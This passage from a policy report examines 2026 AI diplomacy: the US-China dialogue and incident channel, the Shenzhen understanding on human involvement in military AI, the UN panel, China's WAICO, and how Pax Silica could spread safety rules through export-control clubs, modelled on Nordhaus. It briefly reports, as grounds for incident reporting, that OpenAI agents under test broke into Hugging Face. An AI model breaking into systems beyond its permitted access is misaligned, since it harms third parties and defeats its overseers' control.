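| Qatar | Pax Silica Declaration (January 2026); AI Opportunity statement (June 2026); San Francisco Declaration | Non-binding | Supply: enforcement of its own rules | Details of the working groups |
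| Saudi Arabia | Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership (November 2025) | Partnership apparently non-binding; US chip licences enforceable | Supply: licence conditions on chips | Further chip licences |

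## Talks with China and at the United Nations in 2026

China, which has the only AI industry close to America's, belongs to none of the US-led groups. The two governments resumed talks on AI in 2026 after a two-year gap. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to warn each other of serious incidents. A summit in New Delhi, two new UN bodies and a Chinese-led organisation brought in many more countries, but none of these efforts has limited what anyone may build.

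### The Beijing summit and the rumoured safety pact

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI, Geopolitechs reported. He gave no agenda. The White House's summary of the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, farm goods, rare earths and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI.

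Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the United States and China would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists. He ranked the planned AI talks among the three most important achievements of the visit, according to AI Safety in China. Trump was less enthusiastic, telling Fox News it was "a little hard" to put on guardrails while the two countries were competing, though he also said he wanted some.

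Bessent's goal of keeping models from non-state actors would be hard to reach without a change in Chinese practice. Many of China's best models are open-weight, so anyone can download them, including criminal groups. Yet Quartz (2026) reported that Xi presented China as the leading advocate of open-source AI at a conference in Shanghai in July. The goal is also missing from the short summaries that the two governments published in September.

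The United States and China almost certainly did not sign an AI safety pact in May or June, though some websites reported that they had. Neither government has published one, Guo announced only a plan to talk, and the White House listed nothing on AI. In early September, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the coming talks as the first official ones devoted exclusively to AI since Trump's return to office. The two governments are unlikely to have signed a pact before these talks.

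Chinese specialists did not expect a pact either. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggested narrow projects, such as comparing test methods, rehearsing emergencies and setting up a way to communicate about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported exchanges on similar subjects if they were mutual, but said China would not accept risk assessments or compliance rules that the United States had defined alone. AI Safety in China stresses that neither view is government policy. Still, the September agreement was close to Xiao's list.

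### The September talks and the incident channel

Bessent had said the talks could begin within four to eight weeks of the May summit, but they took four months to start. In July, Quartz reported that Beijing wanted technical discussions rather than political ones and still had to decide which ministries to send. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, expected the first meeting to settle little beyond basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

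The talks took place during a weekend of trade negotiations in New York. Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, and told reporters on Sunday 20 September that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that Chinese state media said only that the two men had discussed issues relating to AI.

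The two sides described the weekend's talks differently. China's commerce ministry said they had held their first AI dialogue under the existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent said they had discussed setting up a formal dialogue, as Mueller (2026) reported in *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*.

Economic officials led the talks on both sides, whereas security officials and diplomats had led the 2024 talks in Geneva. Bessent and He deal regularly with the other side and are close to their own leaders. But neither runs an agency that tests AI models, and it isn't obvious which agency either government should send instead. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts at least nine American bodies with some role in frontier AI, none of which is clearly responsible for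 model evaluation, release decisions or diplomacy with China on AI risk. It finds a similar problem in Beijing. An agreement that both presidents support could therefore stall because no office has the job of carrying it out.

Xi arrived in Washington three days after the New York talks. After his visit, each government published a short summary of their agreements on AI. The American summary announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange due by November. It also announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports the same two agreements in nearly the same words. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications,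 according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The summaries differ on one term. The White House said both countries had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese state news agency kept writing "AI". Like the EU, Beijing seems to have let Trump use his preferred term without adopting it.

The incident channel is the most practical result of the year's talks. Xiao had warned in May that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. In July, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing, cites the incident as a reason for keeping the two governments in contact. If the agents had broken into a Chinese bank instead, officials in Beijing would have needed to learn quickly that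 no American agency had sent them.

Whether the channel could do that job depends on details that neither government has published. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still gave no details of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. By contrast, when Washington and Moscow set up their Cold War hotline in 1963, they signed a memorandum that specified the cable route and the equipment at each end. Some people have compared the U.S.-China channel to that hotline, known as the "red telephone."

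A government may also choose not to use such a channel, because reporting an accident could reveal how capable its models are or embarrass a leading company. Neither country has said that reporting is compulsory, so each can decide case by case whether a warning is worth those risks.

### The Shenzhen meeting and military AI

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent raised expectations for the next meeting. He said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to a Reuters story published by The Straits Times as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods could help both countries without revealing much about their models, but it would not oblige any developer to run the tests.

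Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, cited in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on preventing AI risks and keeping the technology under human control. Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", according to the same account, but it does not describe any safety mechanism that the leaders agreed on.

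These positions are closer than headlines such as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggest. Trump objected to worldwide rules, while Xi asked for cooperation between their two governments, which Trump had already accepted in September. Xi's request was also very general. Tsinghua CISS complains that China has not set out a clear public agenda for the dialogue, and that the United States has therefore shaped many of the proposed topics.

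The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026).

Bessent's remarks contain at least two versions of the understanding. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover a drone choosing whom to shoot. In the other, no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. A general who ordered an invasion would meet that condition even if machines then picked every target. Bessent also said "involved", which is weaker than the human "control" over nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in 2024.

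Both militaries could probably accept the narrower version without changing anything. A US defence directive from 2023 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a Chinese position paper from 2021 says that weapons should remain under human control. Neither government wants a computer to start a war between them. Bessent did not discuss missile defence or drone swarms, which are harder cases because a side that waits for human approval may lose.

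China does not seem to have publicly confirmed the military understanding. Its foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI in general but not weapons specifically. The Lima statement had firmer support because both governments published it. Bessent's claim is plausible, since it fits Chinese policy and Beijing does not appear to have contradicted it, but it rests on one American official's television interview. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

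On the same day, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a declaration that covered reducing nuclear risks, an obvious place to include the commitment. *Takeaways from the historic summit between Trump, Xi and Putin* (Kurtenbach, Leung and Madhani, 2026), which contains the Associated Press's summary of the declaration, mentions UN reform, oil supplies and immunity for state officials, but not AI. A sentence on human control of nuclear weapons would have extended the Lima statement to Russia, as Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had proposed in May.

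The table sets out what each government has said about AI at each stage.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | What exists in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Officials described planned talks in interviews | The leaders agreed to launch a dialogue | No joint text |
| New York, September | The United States proposed a notification mechanism | The first AI dialogue took place | No joint text |
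| Washington, September | A dialogue and an incident channel, under the name "SI" | The same, under the name "AI" | Two short, matching summaries |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans must be involved in major military actions | Xi called for coordination and human control | No joint text; separate Chinese summary |

It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue happened. Yonhap took the September deadline to refer to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent had said this meeting would advance the dialogue. There seem to be no later reports of a separate session. If the two presidents' conversation was the second round, the technical exchange on testing that Bessent described may not have started.

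At the meeting, the two governments also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). That plan could include the details the incident channel still lacks.

### The November chip rules and the meeting in Miami

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued rules that further restrict Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that remote access "has been curtailed".

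Chip rental had been an obvious gap in the controls, since a Chinese developer that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in a country such as Malaysia to train a model. Closing the gap is legally awkward because of the Commerce Department's past opinions on remote use. It would be easier for officials to attach conditions to chip sales that require foreign data centres to control who rents the chips. This would shift much of the enforcement work to companies and governments in third countries.

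Domestic politics may have affected the timing. Nvidia's chief executive had resigned on 12 November amid allegations that he had been involved with a Chinese spy. Beijing denied that the woman was a spy. According to *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026), American officials said beforehand that Trump would not raise the affair with Xi. Bessent said afterwards that it had not come up.

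China can still buy some American AI chips. The best available under licence is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product that Trump cleared for sale in December 2025. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own supply chain. In May, Trump also told reporters that China had chosen not to approve purchases, according to Fudan University. Both men have an interest in playing down demand for chips that Washington restricts, but the low orders fit Beijing's policy of self-sufficiency.

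The administration sees no contradiction between tightening chip rules and discussing safety. Bessent argued that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and that American companies needed to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. Beijing had linked chip rules and safety at the 2024 talks, but Xi still asked for cooperation three days after the new rules.

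Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of the year. AsiaOne expects them to deal with a planned round of tariff cuts and the future of their tariff truce, but mentions no AI agreement in preparation.

### The New Delhi declaration

The February summit in New Delhi was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park and the first in a developing country. Eighty-eight countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and Britain, had endorsed its declaration by 21 February. The declaration was the first summit statement since Bletchley to have both American and Chinese support.

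The summit had no mandate to make rules, and its declaration is mainly about how to spread the benefits of AI. The declaration covers access to computing power and data, economic growth, scientific research, skills and energy efficiency. Its new forums and shared collections of tools are voluntary. One of its seven themes is secure and trusted AI, under which governments recognise the value of technical safeguards and voluntary measures by industry. The text sets no risk thresholds, although ministers at Seoul in 2024 had planned to develop them.

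AI companies made separate promises at the summit to publish aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve how they test models in different languages and cultures. Such tests have some safety value, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi. But the New Delhi promises include no limits on development comparable to those companies had accepted at Seoul.

The United States signed the New Delhi declaration even though Kratsios used the summit to repeat his rejection of global AI governance. Signing was consistent with his position because the declaration leaves governance to each country. A year earlier in Paris, the United States had refused to sign a statement that also had no binding rules, so the texts' different emphasis probably explains the change. The New Delhi text treats AI mainly as an opportunity, as Vance had asked in Paris.

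Many countries accepted the declaration, but they agreed on very little. The declaration shows that American and Chinese officials can accept the same wording on AI, at least when it requires nothing of them. Switzerland is to host the next summit in 2027.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025 to carry out the plans in the Global Digital Compact. Both deal only with civilian AI, so neither can discuss the military questions that Bessent raised in Shenzhen.

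The first is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may have the same nationality. Each year they must publish a report summarising the evidence on AI's capabilities, benefits and risks. The resolution requires the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", wording borrowed from the UN's climate panel. The members can therefore tell governments that a danger is growing but cannot recommend a particular law.

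The United States let the panel's founding resolution pass by consensus but voted against the list of members in February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States and with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. This objection is hard to reconcile with the panel's powers, since it can only write reports. A stronger objection is that governments may use an official scientific summary to justify rules that the United States opposes.

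The panel went ahead anyway, with two American and two Chinese members. The Americans don't speak for their government, so Washington has no official voice in the panel's work, but they do give it some connection to that work. This could be useful later, because arms control usually depends on some agreement about the facts. If American and Chinese scientists signed the same assessment of a risk, their governments would have a starting point for negotiations.

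The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is open to every UN member, along with companies, researchers and campaigners. Its mandate is to let them discuss international cooperation, share experience and hear from the panel. The General Assembly scheduled the first session for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Each session ends with a summary by the two co-chairs. Governments do not negotiate or adopt the summary, so none has to accept anything in it.

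This format keeps the Dialogue from collapsing over disputed wording, but the Dialogue cannot produce an agreement, only help governments find out what they might agree on elsewhere. The title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) gives a pessimistic view of that season's meetings. China has consistently wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance, while Kratsios had rejected central international control of AI before the Dialogue began.

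The UN process's one clear advantage over Pax Silica is that it includes both the United States and China, as well as nearly all the countries that build no frontier models. Those countries will still suffer if a model helps someone make a biological weapon. But the UN process has limited use for restraining the companies that build frontier models, because the United States takes little interest in it.

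### China's AI cooperation organisation

China also began building its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and Xi launched it a year later at the annual AI conference in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Quartz reports that 29 countries signed on. Asia Times (2026) says China formed partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, so Quartz's figure may include China.

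China's organisation started out slightly larger than Pax Silica, although its members control far fewer of the choke points in the AI supply chain. Quartz compares its membership with 35 for Pax Silica, but 35 is the figure for the AI Opportunity statement.

The organisation is meant to help countries cooperate on developing and governing AI. In Shanghai, Xi promised training programmes for developing countries and called for shared governance rules and technical standards. He also criticised countries that put their own security above that of others, which Quartz took as a reference to American chip controls. Training and free open-weight models are of practical use to a government with few engineers and little money, whereas Pax Silica mainly offers investment to countries that have something its supply chains need.

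Washington opposes the organisation, as the State Department's draft letter of August showed. Neither the United States nor its main AI partners have joined, so any rules the organisation writes would not cover most of the world's frontier developers. They could cover Chinese developers, and binding rules for those developers could contribute meaningfully to safety, but China has not publicly offered to accept any.

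The organisation launched with members and a headquarters but apparently no AI controls. It may still outlast Pax Silica, because an international organisation with a permanent headquarters usually has a founding treaty and its own staff. Technical standards could then become its main source of influence. If dozens of countries adopt Chinese methods for testing and certifying AI, American companies that want to sell there will have to comply with them.

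### Chinese warnings about AI risk

Some prominent Chinese figures and institutions warned of severe dangers from AI in 2026. In February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference. During Trump's visit in May, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, warned in an essay that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, the essay argued that only the United States and China could lead the world towards effective governance of AI.

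Just before the Beijing summit, the official newspaper People's Daily published a milder warning. It called AI safety risks "increasingly apparent" and listed them alongside climate change as a challenge that China and the United States share.

Such statements weaken the common American argument that China would never slow down for safety. But they are not policy, and Beijing has other reasons to encourage them, since warnings about global danger support its case for UN-led governance and make the United States look irresponsible for refusing it.

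A better test will be whether Chinese negotiators bring specific proposals to the next round of talks. They could list the kinds of incident that each side must report, or suggest a shared way to check whether a model evades human oversight. Xi included neither proposal when he asked in Shenzhen that AI remain under human control.

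## What the alliances could contribute to controlling AI worldwide

None of the American agreements limits what a developer may build. But the members of Pax Silica make most of the world's advanced chips and the machines that produce them, and American companies run most of the leading models. Governments that can supply or withhold this technology can influence countries that haven't signed any of the agreements. So far they have mainly used that influence to keep technology from China, but they could also use it to spread safety rules.

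### Joint supply controls

An export control at a choke point works only if every important supplier applies it. If the Dutch government refused to license the sale of a chipmaking machine to China and Japan licensed a similar one, the Dutch manufacturer would lose a sale with little effect on China. Governments therefore need a common list of products with technical thresholds. They also need to tell each other about refused licences and promise not to approve a sale that another government has refused.

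Pax Silica has none of this yet. Each member applies its own export law, and the United States fills some of the gaps by applying its law to foreign goods made with American technology.

The closest precedent is COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc and China from about 1950 to 1994. COCOM had no treaty, but its members kept common lists of restricted products, and any member could veto another's request for an exception to sell one. A non-binding group can therefore run strict controls for decades if its members fear the same country and agree on the details.

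Companies also evaded COCOM's controls. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet navy computer-controlled milling equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers. The Allies did not expose the sale until years later.

COCOM had an easier task than Pax Silica would, because COCOM's members traded relatively little with the Soviet Union. China is a major market for almost every Pax Silica member, so each export licence they refuse costs them more.

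COCOM's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is much weaker. Its 42 members, which include Russia but not China, set its control lists by consensus, but none can veto another's exports. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, disagreement with Moscow has made the lists hard to update. The United States and several partners have responded by adopting matching controls on some chipmaking and quantum technology outside the arrangement.

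Pax Silica could do the same more systematically. Four of the ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration (Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE) are not Wassenaar members. Singapore and the UAE are also major trading hubs through which smugglers might send chips, so a shared list would be more useful if they adopted it.

Taiwan is a special case because it makes most of the advanced chips but few governments recognise it as a state. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, points to a solution from nuclear policy. Taiwan accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way agreement that includes the United States. A similar agreement could cover its chip factories.

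### Tracking chips and cargo

Export licences achieve little if officials cannot tell where the chips went. Pax Pass, the cargo platform planned for Panama, is the coalition's main attempt to track them. The U.S. State Department (2026) wants it to include cryptographic cargo verification, in which each company or customs office that handled a shipment would digitally sign its record so that later tampering could be detected.

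The best evidence on the funding is the U.S. State Department's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026), a set of official answers to applicants, which gives a total of $50 million for both phases. The public grant listing shows zero, and Bean writes that the administration requested $50 billion from Congress. Bean's figure is almost certainly a mistake, because it is roughly what the United States spends on diplomacy and foreign aid in a year.

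That $50 million has to pay for the Panama pilot and any expansion to other countries. The department told applicants to give a definite budget for Panama but only a planning estimate for the second phase. It will choose the later countries once the pilot has succeeded. The deadline came eight days after the public announcement in August, but applicants had longer than that to prepare, since the department was already answering their questions on 17 July.

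One applicant asked what would happen if a shipping company ran the platform that determines whose cargo moves fastest. The department replied that applicants must disclose such conflicts of interest, and that it would include any safeguards in the final award. Foreign governments will want to see those safeguards before they share customs data. They would also keep the final say on their own cargo, since customs decisions remain subject to national law, according to Bureaucracy Times.

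Pax Pass would leave large gaps even if it worked perfectly. A digital signature proves that nobody has altered a declaration, but the declaration may have been false from the start. Tracking also ends at delivery, after which the buyer can resell the chips or rent them to a Chinese developer over the internet. Closing that gap would require continuous checks inside data centres, like those G42 has proposed. Officials could still know where a chip is without knowing what model it is training.

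### Shared testing and incident reports

Testing could do more for safety than any cargo system, because it can reveal a dangerous model before its release. Allied governments could divide the testing between them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that one country's institute might specialise in biological risks while another studies the internal workings of models. Developers would also prefer giving a model to one group of testers to repeating similar tests in a dozen countries.

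The paper sets out a path in five stages:

1. National institutes test the newest frontier models.
2. They build a network to share data and methods.
3. Governments turn the agreed methods into common standards at the AI summits.
4. An international agency begins to monitor whether companies meet the standards.
5. The agency tries out inspections of data centres.

Governments have not got past the second stage. The institutes have formed a network and compared their methods, but the summits never produced the risk thresholds ministers planned in Seoul. The autumn dispute over Britain's early access to American models showed that shared testing depends on the US government's permission.

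The paper presents the IAEA's history as encouraging. The agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Its inspections became much more intrusive over the following decades, and it now has 178 member countries. Starting small is sensible, but AI developers release more capable models every few months, so an AI agency would have much less time to grow.

Incident reporting would be easier to start. Members would need a common definition of a serious incident, a deadline for reporting it and an office in each capital that can receive warnings at any hour. The EU and the United States have each told developers to report some incidents, but no published agreement provides for them to exchange these reports.

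The Pax Silica working group on security and resilience could arrange for members to share information about AI security incidents, even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, companies in other member countries would have wanted to know quickly how the agents got in, if only to protect themselves.

### Access in return for safeguards

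The United States already attaches security conditions to its chip licences for Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and it could add safety conditions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would deny the best chips to countries outside it.

Hosted models give the supplier even more control, because it can change what they do, watch how customers use them or switch them off. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) compares these models with fighter aircraft, which the United States has sometimes sold to allies in less capable versions, though a fighter changes little after delivery. The article predicts that close allies will bargain for better models and shorter delays, while other partners will get more limited versions.

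It recommends that Washington write down the terms before this hierarchy develops by accident. Allies would learn what determines their level of access, when the United States can restrict it and how they are protected against a sudden cut-off. In return, those with the best access would accept common cybersecurity standards, incident reporting, controls on end users and limits on passing the technology on.

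This would be a better bargain than the "trusted partners" exemption discussed at the G7, because both sides would take on duties. Even governments that do not worry much about catastrophic risk would have a reason to adopt incident reporting. But the US commitments would be hard to make credible, since a future president could withdraw any non-binding guarantee.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group shows that such conditions can work without a treaty. Seven nuclear exporters, including the Soviet Union, formed it after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The group's guidelines are not legally binding, but since 1992 its members have agreed to sell reactors and fuel to countries not recognised as nuclear-weapon states only if the buyer opens all its nuclear facilities to IAEA inspectors.

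Two features made this possible. The inspectors already existed, so suppliers did not have to rely on a buyer's assurances. Both superpowers also belonged to the group, because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. China joined in 2004.

The group also shows how favouritism weakens a rule. In 2008, at Washington's urging, it exempted India from the requirement for full inspections. China later built more reactors for Pakistan, which also lacks full inspections, and argued that an earlier contract allowed it. If Washington waived safety conditions for a favoured chip buyer, other suppliers would probably waive them for their own favoured buyers.

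### Why a club needs penalties

These mechanisms could reinforce one another in a club that rewards members and penalises outsiders. Nordhaus (2015) worked out the theory for climate change in *Climate Clubs*. Each country pays the full cost of cutting its own emissions but gets only a small part of the benefit, so it is tempted to free-ride on the cuts others make. In his basic model, a country acting alone sets a carbon price equal to its share of the world economy multiplied by the global damage from a ton of carbon dioxide. Ten equal countries would each set a price at a tenth of the efficient level, and with countries of realistic sizes the average is about 12 per cent of that level.

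Voluntary agreements hardly improve on this. As more countries join, each has to do more for the others and is more tempted to leave. Nordhaus finds that without penalties, stable groups of identical countries contain only two or three members.

His solution is for members to adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. He simulated 15 regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff:

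| Minimum carbon price per ton | Result |
|---|---|
| Any, with no tariff | No region joins |
| $25 | Every region joins at a tariff of about 2 to 3 per cent |
| $50 | A 5 per cent tariff achieves over 90 per cent of the possible gains |
| $100 | Even a 10 per cent tariff fails to bring everyone in |

For example, at a carbon price of $25 and with all other rich countries already members, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining a club without penalties. With a 4 per cent tariff, it would gain $44.1 billion a year, because it would avoid the tariff on its own exports and profit from taxing imports from the countries still outside.

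The club struggles at $100 because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply as the target gets stricter, while the tariff does no more harm than before. Many regions would therefore rather pay the penalty. Nordhaus also tested the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, as a club without penalties, and it collapsed in every simulation.

He assumes, optimistically, that outsiders do not retaliate. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, let outsiders respond with trade taxes and still find that a well-designed club can include every country. A club founded by the EU and the United States can cut global emissions by 18.6 per cent. If China is also a founder, the cut is 28.0 per cent, or 68 per cent of what an ideal global carbon tax would achieve.

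Pax Silica currently resembles the club without penalties. It has grown quickly because joining requires almost nothing of members, so the number of signatures is poor evidence that it could enforce a demanding rule. Membership does bring small rewards, such as a State Department "concierge" pilot, reported by ExecutiveGov, to help partners acquire American AI products.

Separate rewards for each partner can make an agreement unstable, however. Nordhaus gives the example of three regions that share a gain of 300 equally. Two of them can propose to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and someone can always undercut the new deal in the same way. He therefore prefers one rule and one penalty for everyone. The United States makes a different bargain with each country, which encourages this kind of renegotiation.

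### A worked example for AI

An example with invented numbers shows how the theory might apply to AI. Ten countries of equal size are deciding whether to adopt a safety rule, such as testing models before release. The rule costs each country that adopts it $10 billion a year. Because AI accidents and attacks cross borders, each adoption also saves each of the ten countries $3 billion a year in expected damage.

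If all ten countries adopt the rule, each spends $10 billion and saves $30 billion, a net gain of $20 billion. But a country that adopts it saves only $3 billion from its own adoption, for the same $10 billion. Each country is therefore $7 billion better off staying out, whatever the others do, so none of them adopts it.

Now suppose that the adopters form a club and deny outsiders their best chips and models. An outsider loses $2 billion for every member of the club. Members also suffer, because each loses $0.5 billion in sales for every country still outside. If *m* countries are already members, another one gains by joining when:

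2*m* > 7 + 0.5(9 − *m*)

The left side is the penalty the country escapes by joining, and the right side is the net cost of the rule plus the sales the country would lose to those still outside. With four members, the penalty is 8 and the cost is 9.5, so the country stays out. With five, the penalty is 10 and the cost is 9, so it joins. Members would therefore leave a club of four, while a club of six would keep its members and grow until every country belonged and none paid a penalty or lost sales to outsiders.

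The number of members needed changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Members needed before another country gains by joining |
|---|---|
| No penalty for outsiders | No number is enough |
| The basic example | 5 |
| Members earn $0.5 billion per outsider instead of losing it, as they might from a tariff | 2 |
| Outsiders can replace half of what they are denied | 8 |
| Outsiders can replace three-quarters of it | No number is enough |
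| A stricter rule costs $22 billion and saves each country $6 billion | 9 |

Withholding chips is a more expensive penalty to impose than Nordhaus's tariff, because a small tariff can benefit the country that imposes it, while a refused sale loses money. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) warns that making access to the best chips conditional on joining an oversight scheme could seriously hurt the American chip industry. Exporters would therefore lobby against the penalty as soon as it began to work.

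Because real countries are not equal, the United States could impose much of the penalty by itself and would not need five partners to start. But no one could impose a similar penalty on the United States, which has no general law requiring frontier models to pass safety tests. A club that spread safety rules would need Washington to accept them too.

Control over access to its market gives the EU some means of encouraging other states to join an accord. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) points out that the AI Act keeps systems that break its rules out of the European market, and suggests that a similar measure by the United States and China would give other states a strong reason to sign. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that democracies together block AI agents that lack a safety certificate, so that developers would compete to show that their systems are safe.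 The Trump administration is unlikely to help create broader market restrictions of this kind, because it has spent two years attacking European digital rules as trade barriers.

Partial success is also less valuable with AI than with climate change. Every ton of carbon dioxide emissions that a club prevents reduces the damage a little. With AI, a single developer outside the club might cause a catastrophe, so care by nine countries out of ten may not be nearly enough. Nordhaus warns that a catastrophic threshold in the damage could make coalitions unstable.

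### Lessons from the Montreal Protocol

The best example of a successful club is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Members had to ban imports of these chemicals from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. A non-member that showed it was following the rules could be treated as a member, so any government could avoid the bans by complying.

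To encourage developing countries to join, members also gave them ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them pay for the change. China and India both joined after the fund's creation, and every member of the United Nations is now a party. The threat of trade restrictions and the money together brought everyone in, so members rarely had to use the restrictions.

The treaty had two advantages that an AI agreement would lack. Chemical companies were developing affordable substitutes, so countries did not have to give up refrigerators. Customs officers could also identify a cylinder of banned gas, but an untested AI model looks the same as one that has passed its tests.

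Pax Silica could still copy the combination of penalties and help. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) finds that security agreements often offer states clear benefits for joining or staying, and that many international bodies cannot directly enforce their rules. Members of an AI club would therefore have to apply the penalties themselves. The richer members could reward poorer countries with computing power and help with testing, which would cost far less than a catastrophe.

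### Whether a bloc can spread safety rules

The first argument against relying on these alliances is that their texts contain almost no safety obligations. An alliance can spread only the rules its members share, and Pax Silica's members share an interest in secure supply chains. If Washington enforced the current declarations by withholding chips, it would push other countries to exclude Chinese equipment but not to test AI models.

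A bloc may also deepen the rivalry that makes it hard to agree on safety rules. China's Science and Technology Daily argues that excluding China will slow innovation and lose Western companies customers, since AI relies on open-source work and a global division of labour. The newspaper reflects the government's position, but a Chinese official who believes its argument has reason to suspect that any American safety proposal is meant to hold China back.

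China is also offering countries an alternative. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts the new Chinese-led organisation, which any state can join regardless of its political system, with Western groups that require shared values. That description of Western groups fits the Global Partnership on AI, which advanced economies founded in 2020 on democratic values, better than Pax Silica. Pax Silica's members include the UAE, Qatar and Kazakhstan, which are not democracies.

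The more serious problem is that China could do nothing to escape the penalties. Any country can join Nordhaus's club by adopting the carbon price, but Washington has not said what safety rule China could adopt to buy Nvidia's best chips. Without such an offer, the controls may slow Chinese developers but give them no reason to be more careful. In the climate results, adding China to the founders increased the cut in emissions by about half, which suggests how much is lost by leaving it out.

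Defenders of the coalition can reasonably reply that governments often start with a small group because a text that everyone must accept tends to be empty, as the New Delhi declaration was. Bean adds that AI still depends on physical hardware, which no country can secure alone. Allies who have agreed on definitions and on how to track chips would also have something concrete to offer Beijing later. Trump and Xi have already discussed AI despite the rivalry between their countries.

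The case that the alliances could contribute to worldwide AI controls would be stronger if the allies were preparing an offer. COCOM's members restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union for four decades, but they never intended the restrictions to make the Soviet Union safer. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which included Moscow from the start, spread nuclear inspections. Pax Silica is set up more like COCOM than like the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

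### How far open-weight models limit control

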